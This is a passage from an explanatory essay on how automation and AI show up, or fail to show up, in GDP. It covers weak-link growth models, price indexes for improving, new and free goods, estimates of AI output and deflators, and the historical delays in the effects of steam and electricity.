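Most of the possible gain comes early. After a tenfold improvement, the task that started at 10 percent of costs accounts for about 1 percent, so further progress on it adds little. Chained GDP would show these smaller gains.

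Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links", because the tasks that improve least limit what the others can achieve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Weak links make the gains from AI much smaller than one would guess from the speed at which AI improves, but not smaller than Acemoglu's kind of arithmetic suggests. A cost saving can't exceed 100 percent, so for a task with 10 percent of costs his method gives a gain of at most 10 percent. The exact answer above is 11 percent, or 23 percent if the people who used to do the task move to the other one and do it equally well.

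Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to software, which they put at about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with their preferred value of 0.3. The 2 percent figure is roughly the GDP share of the publishing industries that sell software, so it probably misses a lot of the programming that firms do for themselves.

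They also consider all cognitive work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they assume earns a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited productivity in this work would raise GDP by 18 percent (the formula gives 19) if the output of all other tasks stayed fixed. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, without any extra machines, the same model would give about 48 percent. A higher elasticity makes an even larger difference. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple even if no workers moved.

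There is reasonable evidence that the elasticity between tasks is below one. Studies of how readily firms replace labour with capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower than that, because these studies include the effect of automating more tasks. The share of US business income that goes to computers has also fallen, despite the enormous growth in computing power. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since dropped to 3.0 percent, so the increase that Whelan found up to 1998 didn't last. None of this shows what the elasticity would be for machines that can do most cognitive work.

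### Baumol's cost disease and the farms

Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, is the effect of weak links on wages, prices and jobs. Wages rise in industries where productivity grows quickly. Employers in industries where it grows slowly have to match those wages to keep their staff, so they raise their prices even though their work hasn't changed. If customers don't buy much less as a result, these industries make up a growing share of the economy.

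Suppose 100 workers either make chairs or play concerts, and customers always want ten chairs for every concert. Each worker can make ten chairs or play one concert a day. With half the workers in each job, they produce 500 chairs and 50 concerts a day. If a chairmaker's productivity doubles, only a third of the workers need to make chairs, and output of both goods rises by 33 percent. A second doubling adds 20 percent and a third adds 11 percent. By then, almost nine in ten workers are musicians. Growth slows as chairmaking's share of the economy shrinks, as it did with brass in Wentworth's example.

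Farming is the largest real example. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 percent do. As machines took over most of the work, farming's share of GDP fell from roughly 8 percent in 1930 to about 1 percent, because people only want so much food. Jones and Tonetti estimate that total factor productivity in US agriculture has grown 3.3 percent a year since 1950, against 1.2 percent for private business as a whole. But growth of 3.3 percent adds about 0.26 percentage points to total growth when an industry is 8 percent of GDP, and about 0.03 points when it is 1 percent.

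The larger gain came from what former farm workers and their children did instead. If feeding the country took 40 of every 100 workers in 1900 and takes 2 now, 98 are left to make everything else, up from 60. That is 63 percent more, or about 0.4 percent a year over 120 years. This rough estimate assumes that people who left farming became as productive as everyone else, and it ignores the workers who make tractors and fertiliser. Still, it suggests that automating nearly all of the country's most common kind of work added less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Nobody could identify that effect from the GDP figures without knowing what had happened on the farms.

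### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure this for the whole US economy. They use official statistics on output, capital, labour and incomes for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, plus four other industries from 1987 to 2017. Their main equation is:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (growth in capital productivity − growth in labour productivity)

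Productivity growth here refers to individual tasks: how quickly machines get better at the tasks they already do, and how quickly people get better at theirs without machines. Baseline growth is the rate at which people improve plus the growth rate of Z.

Official statistics give TFP growth and the capital share but not the other terms. To estimate those, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly firms automated tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list at least 100 essential tasks for an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated on average 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

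When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at any task. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Actual productivity growth of the kind equivalent to adding workers was 2.3 percent, which leaves about −0.1 percent for baseline growth. Improvements in machines must therefore account for nearly all of the 1.2 percent growth in TFP. Because capital earns only 35 percent of income, its productivity must have grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour's.

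| Industry | TFP growth per year | Human tasks automated per year | Capital's lead over labour, points per year | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

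Capital leads by at least 3 points in every row. The very small improvement in people is less surprising given that the official figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti say that today's graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

The last column gives estimates for a hypothetical in which machines kept improving after 1950 (after 1987 for the last four industries) but never took over another task. In private business, their work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. Because rapid progress would have applied to a shrinking part of the economy, 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. This assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti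 concede might not be true.

The 87 percent is only one possible answer to how much growth came from automation. If automation means just the moment of switching, the answer is zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, gives "around half". An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, from January 2026, attributed essentially all growth to automation, with capital's lead at 5 points or more. The paper is still a preliminary draft.

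The automation rate is the weakest part of the evidence, and Jones and Tonetti call it a "heroic measurement". If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, capital's lead in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software labour leads instead. The elasticity matters less. Capital's lead in private business is 2.2 points at an elasticity of 0.1 and 6.2 points at 0.5. The finding of at least 3 points therefore depends heavily on how accurately ChatGPT can estimate what machines did in 1957.

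### Projections for AI

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas to their model. In this model, automation helps produce ideas, and ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.

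Their faster scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Growth after 2040 depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. The scenario begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the US has not sustained, so its dates already look too early.

These projections have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses the January figure, which had output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a fast scenario with 13 percent growth by 2040 but considers even that too slow, and predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation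 to come sooner. The formula can't settle this because the speed at which machines will take over the remaining tasks is one of its inputs, and past data are a poor guide to that speed if AI is different in kind from earlier machines.

### Reading GDP backwards

Even if automation raises GDP in a predictable way, the amount of automation can't be inferred from GDP growth, as the industries in the table show. Motor vehicles, retail and software had almost the same TFP growth, between 1.7 and 1.8 percent a year, yet by Jones and Tonetti's measure firms automated human tasks twice as fast in software as in retail. Software and computers both automated quickly, but TFP grew seven times as fast in computers as in software.

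The test with half the automation rate uses the same figures for output, capital, labour and incomes. Both rates fit actual growth, even though machines pulled far ahead of people after 1950 under one rate and hardly did under the other.

Splitting productivity growth into a part that acts like extra capital and a part that acts like extra labour gives a partial clue. In private business, the capital part was −1.0 percent a year. In the task model, automation can explain this odd result because it spreads machines over more tasks and leaves less capital for each. A fall in Z would also lower the number, so it doesn't measure automation alone.

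To infer automation from GDP, Jones and Tonetti need data on capital, hours and income shares, and a separate estimate, which they get from ChatGPT, of which tasks machines did in each decade. They also have to assume a value for the elasticity, and to assume that markets are competitive and incomes reflect what each input contributes. They assume that automated tasks never go back to people, and that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They defend the last assumption with Moravec's paradox, that tasks which are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Better surveys of what machines do at work could replace ChatGPT's estimates, but they would already show how much firms had automated, and GDP would be needed only to work out what that automation was worth.

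## Quality change, new goods and free goods

The calculations so far assume that the official figures for real output are correct. Statisticians get many of those figures by dividing spending by a price index, the deflator, so any error in the deflator distorts measured output. If spending on phones rises by 5 percent and the deflator shows phone prices rising by 2 percent, recorded phone output grows by about 3 percent. But if the price of a phone of constant quality actually fell by 10 percent, output grew by nearly 17 percent. Such errors are most likely when products are improving, new or free.

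### Better products

The simplest way to measure price changes is the matched-model method, which compares the price of exactly the same product in two periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the US consumer price index (CPI), has used it for mobile phone plans. When the plans it was tracking lost too many customers, it asked phone companies for comparable replacements.

This works badly when sellers leave the prices of old models alone and launch better ones at about the same price. The usual alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and removes that from the price change. In its simplest form, statisticians fit this equation to the prices of many models over several years:

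log price = constant + β × quality + year effect

β is the extra price for better quality within a single year, and the year effects track the price at constant quality.

Suppose a shop sells a laptop for $1,000 and replaces it a year later with one that is twice as fast, also for $1,000. Among laptops on sale in the same year, one that is twice as fast costs 50 percent more. A matched-model index records no price change, because the shop never sells the same laptop in both years. By the hedonic method, last year's laptop would now cost $1,000 / 1.5, or $667, so the price has fallen by a third. If people spend the same amount on laptops as before, real output has risen by 50 percent. Dividing the price by the speed would give a doubling of output, but buyers evidently value a laptop that is twice as fast at less than two laptops.

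The US CPI for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. As the economics blog Conversable Economist explains, this means that a computer with 2005 specifications would have cost that much less in 2018, when few people would have wanted one. It doesn't mean that people paid three quarters less for a computer.

The price of light is a much more extreme case. People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity mainly for light, but a conventional index tracks the prices of these goods and can miss increases in the amount of light they provide. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated how the efficiency of lighting had changed and constructed a price index for light itself, going back to Babylonian times. Compared with this index, a traditional one overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900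 and 1,600, and so understated the growth in its output by the same factor.

Spread over 190 years, that error is only about 3.6 to 4 percent a year, which would be easy to miss in any single year. Nordhaus thought that official figures might have significantly understated the growth of real wages and output since the Industrial Revolution. But light is unusual, because few products have improved so much and most, such as legal advice, have no physical unit that captures most of what buyers want from them.

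### New products

A new product has no price before its launch, so a matched-model index can only track it afterwards. Economists usually deal with this by estimating a reservation price, the price at which nobody would have bought the product, and treating the product's arrival as a fall from that price to the actual one. The economist Jerry Hausman did this for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a new breakfast cereal, and estimated a reservation price of about twice its shop price. According to NBER's *New Products and Price Indices*, he estimated that ignoring new brands may have made the CPI for cereal about 25 percent too high.

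Hausman's best-known example is the mobile phone. Mobile phones went on sale in the US in 1983, and by the end of 1996 over 40 million subscribers were spending about $24 billion a year on them, but the CPI still left them out. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI* (1997), Hausman expected BLS to include them in 1998 or 1999, and BLS did so in 1998.

The official index showed telecommunications prices rising by 1.02 percent a year from 1988. NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* reports that Hausman's corrected index fell by 1.28 percent a year, so the official figure was 2.3 percentage points too high. Hausman later lowered this estimate to between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

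Statisticians could also use a reservation price to value the life-extending pill from the discussion of Wentworth's post. But nobody buys anything at its reservation price, so economists have to estimate it by extending a demand curve well beyond the prices people have actually paid. The estimate can depend heavily on how they extend the curve.

Even a large error in one price index may barely affect recorded GDP growth. If telecommunications made up 2 percent of spending, an error of 2.3 points in its price index would take less than 0.05 points off recorded growth. Mismeasurement could hide a large acceleration in the whole economy only if it were severe in goods that account for a lot of spending, or affected many goods at once.

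### Free products

Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay for something minus what they paid. If someone would have paid $500 for a phone that cost $300, GDP includes the $300 and the other $200 is surplus. When a product is free, all of its value to the user is surplus.

GDP and consumer surplus can move in opposite directions. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 1,000 people each buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone. A year later, they each buy a $300 phone with an equally good camera in it, and no separate camera. Spending falls from $500,000 to $300,000, while the buyers have everything they had before and $200,000 left over. A perfect quality adjustment would count the new phone as a phone plus a camera, so real output would not fall. But BLS only began adjusting the CPI for phone hardware quality in January 2018, and many other countries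 still made no such adjustment when the paper came out.

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to include the value of new and free goods. In its simpler version:

GDP-B growth = (GDP₁ + V₁) / (GDP₀ + V₀) ÷ price growth

V is the amount people would have to receive to give up the free goods and be no worse off. Economists call this willingness to accept. It is hard to measure by asking people, because they have no reason to think carefully about a hypothetical offer.

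Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,885 American Facebook users in the summers of 2016 and 2017. They assigned each person one of twelve sums between $1 and $1,000, and let them choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for that sum. To make the offer real, they carried out the choices of one participant in 200, and monitored Facebook for 30 days to check that people who took the money stayed away. They estimated that half of users would give up Facebook for $42.17 a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $32.53 to $54.47.

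That is about $506 a year, or $102 billion for 202 million American users, roughly half a percent of GDP in 2017. Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so all of this value counts as growth since then. It adds 0.68 percentage points to total growth over the 14 years, or about 0.05 points a year.

Another version of GDP-B starts from a reservation price for Facebook in 2003 and adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that price at $2,152 a year by fitting a line to participants' answers, excluding the offers of $1 and $1,000. Including those two offers would have raised the price to $8,126 and the estimated welfare gain from $231 billion to about $1 trillion. More than a fifth of participants refused $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month, and the result depends a lot on how seriously one takes these answers.

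The researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest sum they would accept to go without their smartphone cameras for a month. One in fifty entered a lottery with a randomly drawn price. If the price was higher than the student's bid, the student received that price, and the researchers covered the lenses with signed tape that would break if peeled off. The bid determined whether a student sold but not how much they received, so students did best by bidding what the cameras were worth to them.

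The students' median valuation was €68.13 a month after smoothing out their preference for round numbers, with a wide interval of €33.53 to €136.78. Analysts put the cost of making such cameras at $20 to $35. The paper's abstract says that cameras added 0.63 percentage points a year to Dutch GDP-B growth, but the figures in its detailed calculation imply 0.21. Both estimates rely on students at one university, who are a weak basis for estimating the effect on a whole country.

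Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that advertising revenue is a poor measure of how much people benefit from free services, because advertisers pay for views and don't care how much viewers benefit. They are replying to the common objection that GDP already includes the advertising that pays for these services. The objection also doesn't apply to Wikipedia, which has no advertising.

A more serious problem is that willingness to accept may overstate how much good a service does. Each participant in the Facebook study considered leaving while everyone else stayed. If their friends had left too, a month without Facebook might have been a much smaller loss. Brynjolfsson (2025), in a talk also titled *GDP-B*, cited research by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control. If someone demands $40 to give up a habit they would rather not have,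 the habit may not be worth $40 to them.

A later study applied the method to ten digital goods in 13 countries and valued them at more than $2.5 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of those countries' GDP, according to Stanford's business school. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns three of the ten goods, but it had no veto over the results.

Free AI services are the newest example. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers and about 400 million weekly users, so only about 4 percent of users paid. GDP does not count the value the others get as household consumption. Brynjolfsson's very preliminary survey results put the median value of access to ChatGPT at $25 a month, about the same as eating bananas or going to museums. If 130 million Americans valued it that much, the total would be $39 billion a year, or just over 0.1 percent of GDP. This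 estimate leaves out people who value access far more than the median, and AI has improved since the survey, but the unmeasured value of free chatbots was probably too small to amount to a boom in 2025.

### Can mismeasurement explain slow productivity growth?

US output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only about 1.3 percent a year over the following decade. Smartphones, search engines and social media spread during that decade, so it was natural to suspect that productivity growth hadn't slowed and that statisticians were missing the gains.

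However, a constant error can't create a slowdown. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth a year in both periods, the true rates were 3.8 and 2.3 percent, and growth still slowed by 1.5 points. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the error grew. This weakens any argument that relies only on the large value of free digital services, because earlier generations had free radio and television. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't correct for such past omissions because nobody measured what radio and television were worth to people when they were new.

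Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that official statistics understated improvements in computers and other information technology both before and after 2004. Because the US made more of this equipment itself in the earlier period, correcting the error raised growth more in that period and made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. They agreed that services like Facebook and Google benefit people, but argued that these mostly help people get more out of their free time, which is different from raising productivity in the market economy. They also judged the gains too small to make up for the loss from slower growth.

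Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested the idea in four ways:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries. If unmeasured digital products were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger where people used or produced more digital technology, but Syverson found no such relationship.
- Had US productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, output by 2015 would have been about $3 trillion a year higher. Existing estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet fell far short of that.
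- For mismeasurement to explain even a modest part of the gap, the true growth of the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to be several times the recorded rate.
- If firms were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, the total for incomes should exceed the total for spending. It did, but the gap opened before productivity slowed, and it came from high profits instead of wages.

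According to Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), both papers conclude that mismeasurement is real but does not explain the slowdown, because it is too small and too weakly related to the slowdown across countries.

Newer surveys give much larger values than Syverson had. Brynjolfsson's preliminary total for 24 kinds of digital service is $900 a month per adult, which would come to nearly $3 trillion a year for some 265 million American adults, about the size of Syverson's gap. But the total counts some value twice, because it adds up categories that partly replace each other, such as social media and news. It also describes 2024 and 2025, and includes value that people already got from the internet in 2004. Nor do larger values for digital services explain why productivity growth didn't slow more in countries that used more digital technology. The case against mismeasurement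 as the main cause of the slowdown still looks strong, though the amount of unmeasured value is less certain than it seemed in 2017.

### Measuring the output of AI

AI is a harder test of these methods than phones or computers because its quality changes so quickly. According to Korinek and McKelvey, statistical offices treat quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers even for technology such as semiconductors.

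To estimate how much computing AI uses, Korinek and McKelvey start from the electricity consumption of US data centres. They work out how many hours of each type of chip this could power, and multiply those hours by the chip's hourly rental price. They measure capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Year | Spending on AI computing | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
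| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.09 million |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.41 million |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million |

Some of this computing trains new models, and some of it runs finished models to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Little public information exists about the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that each gets half. They then construct a deflator for inference:

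1. They take prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For each of several levels of benchmark performance, they find the cheapest model and its price per million tokens. A token is a piece of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one.
2. They compare these prices between neighbouring months and combine the changes in a chained Fisher index. When a model reaches a new top level, that level enters the index a month later. The index falls by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier.
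3. Models have also been using more tokens. Their responses to benchmark questions get about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar buys only 35 / 2.2, or about 16 times as many answers. This is a price fall of about 94 percent.
4. Spending on inference grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2025. Multiplying by 16 gives an increase in real inference output of about 39 times.

The calculation for training uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. This makes real training output grow almost ninefold. With the two halves weighted equally, real AI production grew about 24-fold in 2025.

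Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP". They imagine all AI data centres and laboratories on an island that imports electricity and labour from the rest of the economy and sells AI services to it. In 2025 the island invested about $110 billion of computing in new models and sold about $164 billion of AI services. Adding these and subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour gives an AI GDP of about $250 billion. AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in real terms in each of 2024 and 2025.

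At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 is $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy produced that year. This figure has the same problem as valuing today's smartphones at 1960 prices, because firms would never have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. The 2,600 percent growth measures the increase in computing output of a given benchmark quality, and it doesn't mean that AI became 27 times as valuable each year.

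### Why so little of this appears in GDP

Even with a perfect deflator, most of this growth would not directly raise GDP, because firms buy much of their AI as an intermediate input. Say a law firm spends $1 million on AI services in each of two years and sells $10 million of contracts to households. In the second year, a dollar buys 16 times as much AI. The table values both years at first-year prices.

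| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real output of AI company | $1 million | $16 million |
| Real output of law firm | $10 million | $10 million |
| AI used by law firm | $1 million | $16 million |
| Real value added of law firm | $9 million | −$6 million |
| Real GDP | $10 million | $10 million |

The AI company's real value added rises by $15 million and the law firm's falls by the same amount. The negative number is an artefact of using old prices after such a large price fall, but the two changes cancel at any set of prices. As with the bakery's free software, real GDP rises only if the better AI leads to more or better output somewhere. But AI subscriptions that households pay for are final consumption, so a better deflator would raise real GDP directly.

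Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all quality improvements in AI passed directly into final output, US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound because nobody knows much about how final output depends on AI.

A rough calculation with the Fisher formula shows where numbers of this size come from. AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of US GDP in 2023 and 0.35 percent in 2024, and in real terms it grew 27-fold between the two years. This increase would add almost 4 percentage points to GDP growth if valued at 2023 prices and about 0.3 points if valued at 2024 prices. The Fisher index averages the two and gives about 2 points. Most of the supposed boost therefore comes from valuing the AI of 2024 at 2023 prices, which assumes that the last token a firm used was worth as much as the first. Korinek and McKelvey do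 not claim that mismeasured AI is large enough today to change headline growth materially.

### How fast AI prices really fall

The deflator is accurate only to the extent that equal benchmark scores mean equal value to the buyer. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that this link is uncertain, and that people often use a more powerful model than a simple task needs. Conversable Economist adds that more speed and power may be worth little beyond a certain point. If a model already writes acceptable meeting notes, a much better one will hardly improve them.

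The measured fall in AI prices also depends heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single measure of capability for 782 models and matched it to 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model index of the price per token fell by about 7 percent a year, while a hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The whole difference came from new and more capable models, which entered at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. BLS uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in the CPI, so treating AI the same way would miss most of the decline.

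But 40 percent is far from the 97 percent in Korinek and McKelvey's index. They follow the cheapest model at each level of performance, whereas Zhu's hedonic index weights every listing equally, including expensive models that few people may use. For 56 models with 2025 usage data, Zhu's hedonic index fell about 86 percent a year without weights and 95 percent when he weighted models by tokens bought. These results are much closer to Korinek and McKelvey's, though the sample is small and covers one marketplace.

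The table applies these price changes to the 2.4-fold rise in inference spending in 2025. The last column also adjusts for answers getting 2.2 times longer, as Korinek and McKelvey do.

| Price index | Annual fall per token | Growth factor, tokens | Growth factor, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Zhu, hedonic, all listings | 40% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Zhu, hedonic, 56 models weighted by use | 95% | 52 | 24 |
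| Korinek and McKelvey, cheapest at each level | 97% | 85 | 39 |

Real output of AI answers grew by between 20 percent and 3,800 percent, depending on the index, though the comparison is rough because the periods and samples differ. Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary if their quality adjustments were somewhat too large. This is true for the weighted index, but with the hedonic index for all listings, AI would look like an ordinary fast-growing industry.

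Zhu's own result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks he could test showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it slowed the index's decline from 40 to 29 percent a year, and from 59 to 32 percent under another treatment of measurement error. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't measure. His index also didn't fall between January and July 2026.

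The price of a completed task is closer to what buyers care about than the price of a token, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them. The evidence on task prices conflicts. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of the research organisation Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold, or 92 percent, a year since 2023. In his own data, one version of the per-task index falls and two rise, and none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. He has withdrawn an earlier result on the price per task.

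Zhu's data can't refute the thirteenfold estimate. They include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. His token counts also come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he applied to all earlier months. To find out how the price of AI work has changed, someone will have to record each month how many tokens models need for the same tasks.

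### If AI replaces workers

Korinek and McKelvey accept that earlier fears about mismeasurement came to little, but they argue that AI could be different. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites gave people something to do with their time. In both cases, the benefit had to pass through a person, so human time and attention limited it. AI could replace the person. If it did so across most cognitive work, and robots did so in physical work, that limit would disappear. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his other posts.)

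They expect this to change how AI prices behave. Now, a new model competes mainly with other models, and its price falls quickly. Once AI can do a worker's whole job, buyers will compare its price with the worker's wage, and the price might fall more slowly or even rise. Spending on AI would then grow along with its real output, and more of that growth would show up in GDP, possibly suddenly.

This is essentially the disagreement about weak links again. The quality-adjusted figures for 2024 and 2025 can't settle it, because AI output could rise 39-fold whether many tasks or only a few still needed people.

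Replacing workers with AI also may not make GDP harder to measure. If AI lawyers produced ten times as many contracts, those bought by households would count as final output. Statisticians would need a good price index for contracts, but they would not need to know the quality of the AI. If the index followed the hourly fees of human lawyers, they could miss most of the growth. The measurement problem would move from AI to the services it produces, which make up a far larger share of spending.

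### The 2025 System of National Accounts

Coyle and Poquiz describe how the major 2025 update to the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, treats AI as a distinct type of software. National accounts already count software as investment, so the main benefit is that countries can show AI separately instead of including it in a larger total. Statisticians in Britain and the EU don't yet separate software research and development from purchases of software copies, which makes AI investment hard to find.

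The new rules also recommend recording data as an asset. Statisticians should value it by adding up its production costs: wages, intermediate inputs, wear on equipment and, for commercial producers, a mark-up for expected profit. When a firm produces data that it will itself use for several years, this work will count as investment. This will raise measured GDP, as a similar change for research and development did in the US in 2013.

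Adding up costs is practical, but the total may not reflect what the data are worth. Coyle and Poquiz note that the value of training data changes as the models trained on them improve. AI-generated content is even harder to value this way. A company that makes an advertising jingle with AI may use it for years, which would normally make it an asset, but producing it costs almost nothing. Market prices don't help much either, because it is unclear whether to price the jingle like a song by an unknown amateur or one by Taylor Swift.

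Neither change puts a value on free chatbots or provides a better deflator for AI. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) want statistical offices to begin work on satellite accounts, which are separate tables that add detail without changing GDP. These could include spending on AI computing, its physical capacity and quality-adjusted output. Because their method starts from computing rather than sales, it would also include the answers that AI companies give away.

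Coyle and Poquiz think that even good data on AI purchases would miss some of the transformation. They compare AI to the steam engine. If statisticians in the Industrial Revolution had recorded what each industry bought and sold, their tables would have shown more steam engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out. But they would have needed to count the factories and the textile workers in the towns to see that production had moved from homes into factories.

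## The delay between an invention and its effect on output

Steam is also the usual example of how long an important invention can take to raise output. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam's contribution to British productivity growth was largest between 1850 and 1870. People who expect a lot from AI often cite delays like this to explain why its effect on GDP is still hard to see.

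Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adopts a definition in which such a technology starts with much room for improvement, eventually is widely used for many purposes, and works best in combination with many other technologies.

An invention's effect on output comes late for several reasons. Early versions tend to be expensive or unreliable, so most buyers do better with the old technology. Once the new technology is good enough, buyers still need power lines, software, trained staff or other things to use it with, and often have to reorganise their work. The technology also starts as a tiny share of the economy. By Hulten's rule, a technology that accounts for 0.1 percent of costs and gets 20 percent cheaper each year adds only 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. At 5 percent of costs, the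 same progress adds 1 percentage point.

### Steam in Britain

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth in two parts. The first is the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by steam engines' share of national income. The second is improvement in steam technology, which he measured by the money it saved. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. He multiplied the £3.9 saving by the 9.659 million steam horsepower in Britain at the end of the period. The total was about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which adds about 0.05 percentage points a year when spread over 40 years.

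The table gives his estimates for both parts together, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total from steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

For the first sixty years, steam's contribution was far too small to notice in GDP. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for many businesses. Steam only caught up with water in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Steam engines then made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but they became economical for textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam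 power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

Railways had a much quicker effect. The first major line opened in 1830, and over the next twenty years railways added four times as much to growth as stationary engines did. Investors had put so much money into them that by 1855 their capital stock equaled 30 percent of GDP. A new use of an old invention can therefore affect output within a couple of decades if enough money goes into it, though this one came sixty years after Watt's patent.

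Crafts puts the delay for steam at about 80 years. In the version he published a year later, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he says steam's effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Both figures fit a peak in 1850–70. Even then the effect was modest. His growth accounts imply that output per worker grew about 1.15 percent a year between 1831 and 1873, and that steam supplied roughly a quarter of that growth.

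These figures leave out indirect gains, for instance from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards. Including them would raise steam's total contribution and make the delay look more pronounced.

### Electric motors in American factories

Electricity took about half as long. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to an article on History News Network. But David (1990), who compared the electric dynamo with the computer, found that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. That share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

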